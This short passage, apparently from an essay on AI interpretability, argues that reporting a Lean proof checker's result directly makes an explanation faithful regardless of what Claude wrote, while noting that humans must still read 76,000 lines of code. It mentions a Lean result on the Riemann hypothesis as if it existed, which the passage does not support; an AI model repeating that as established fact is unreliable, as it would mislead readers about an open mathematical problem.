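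The interpretability claim is stronger under this definition if the system reports the solver's result directly. Lean's result on the Riemann hypothesis depends only on the code and the rules of logic, not on anything Claude may have written about it. This guarantees faithfulness, but number theorists still have to understand 76,000 lines of code.
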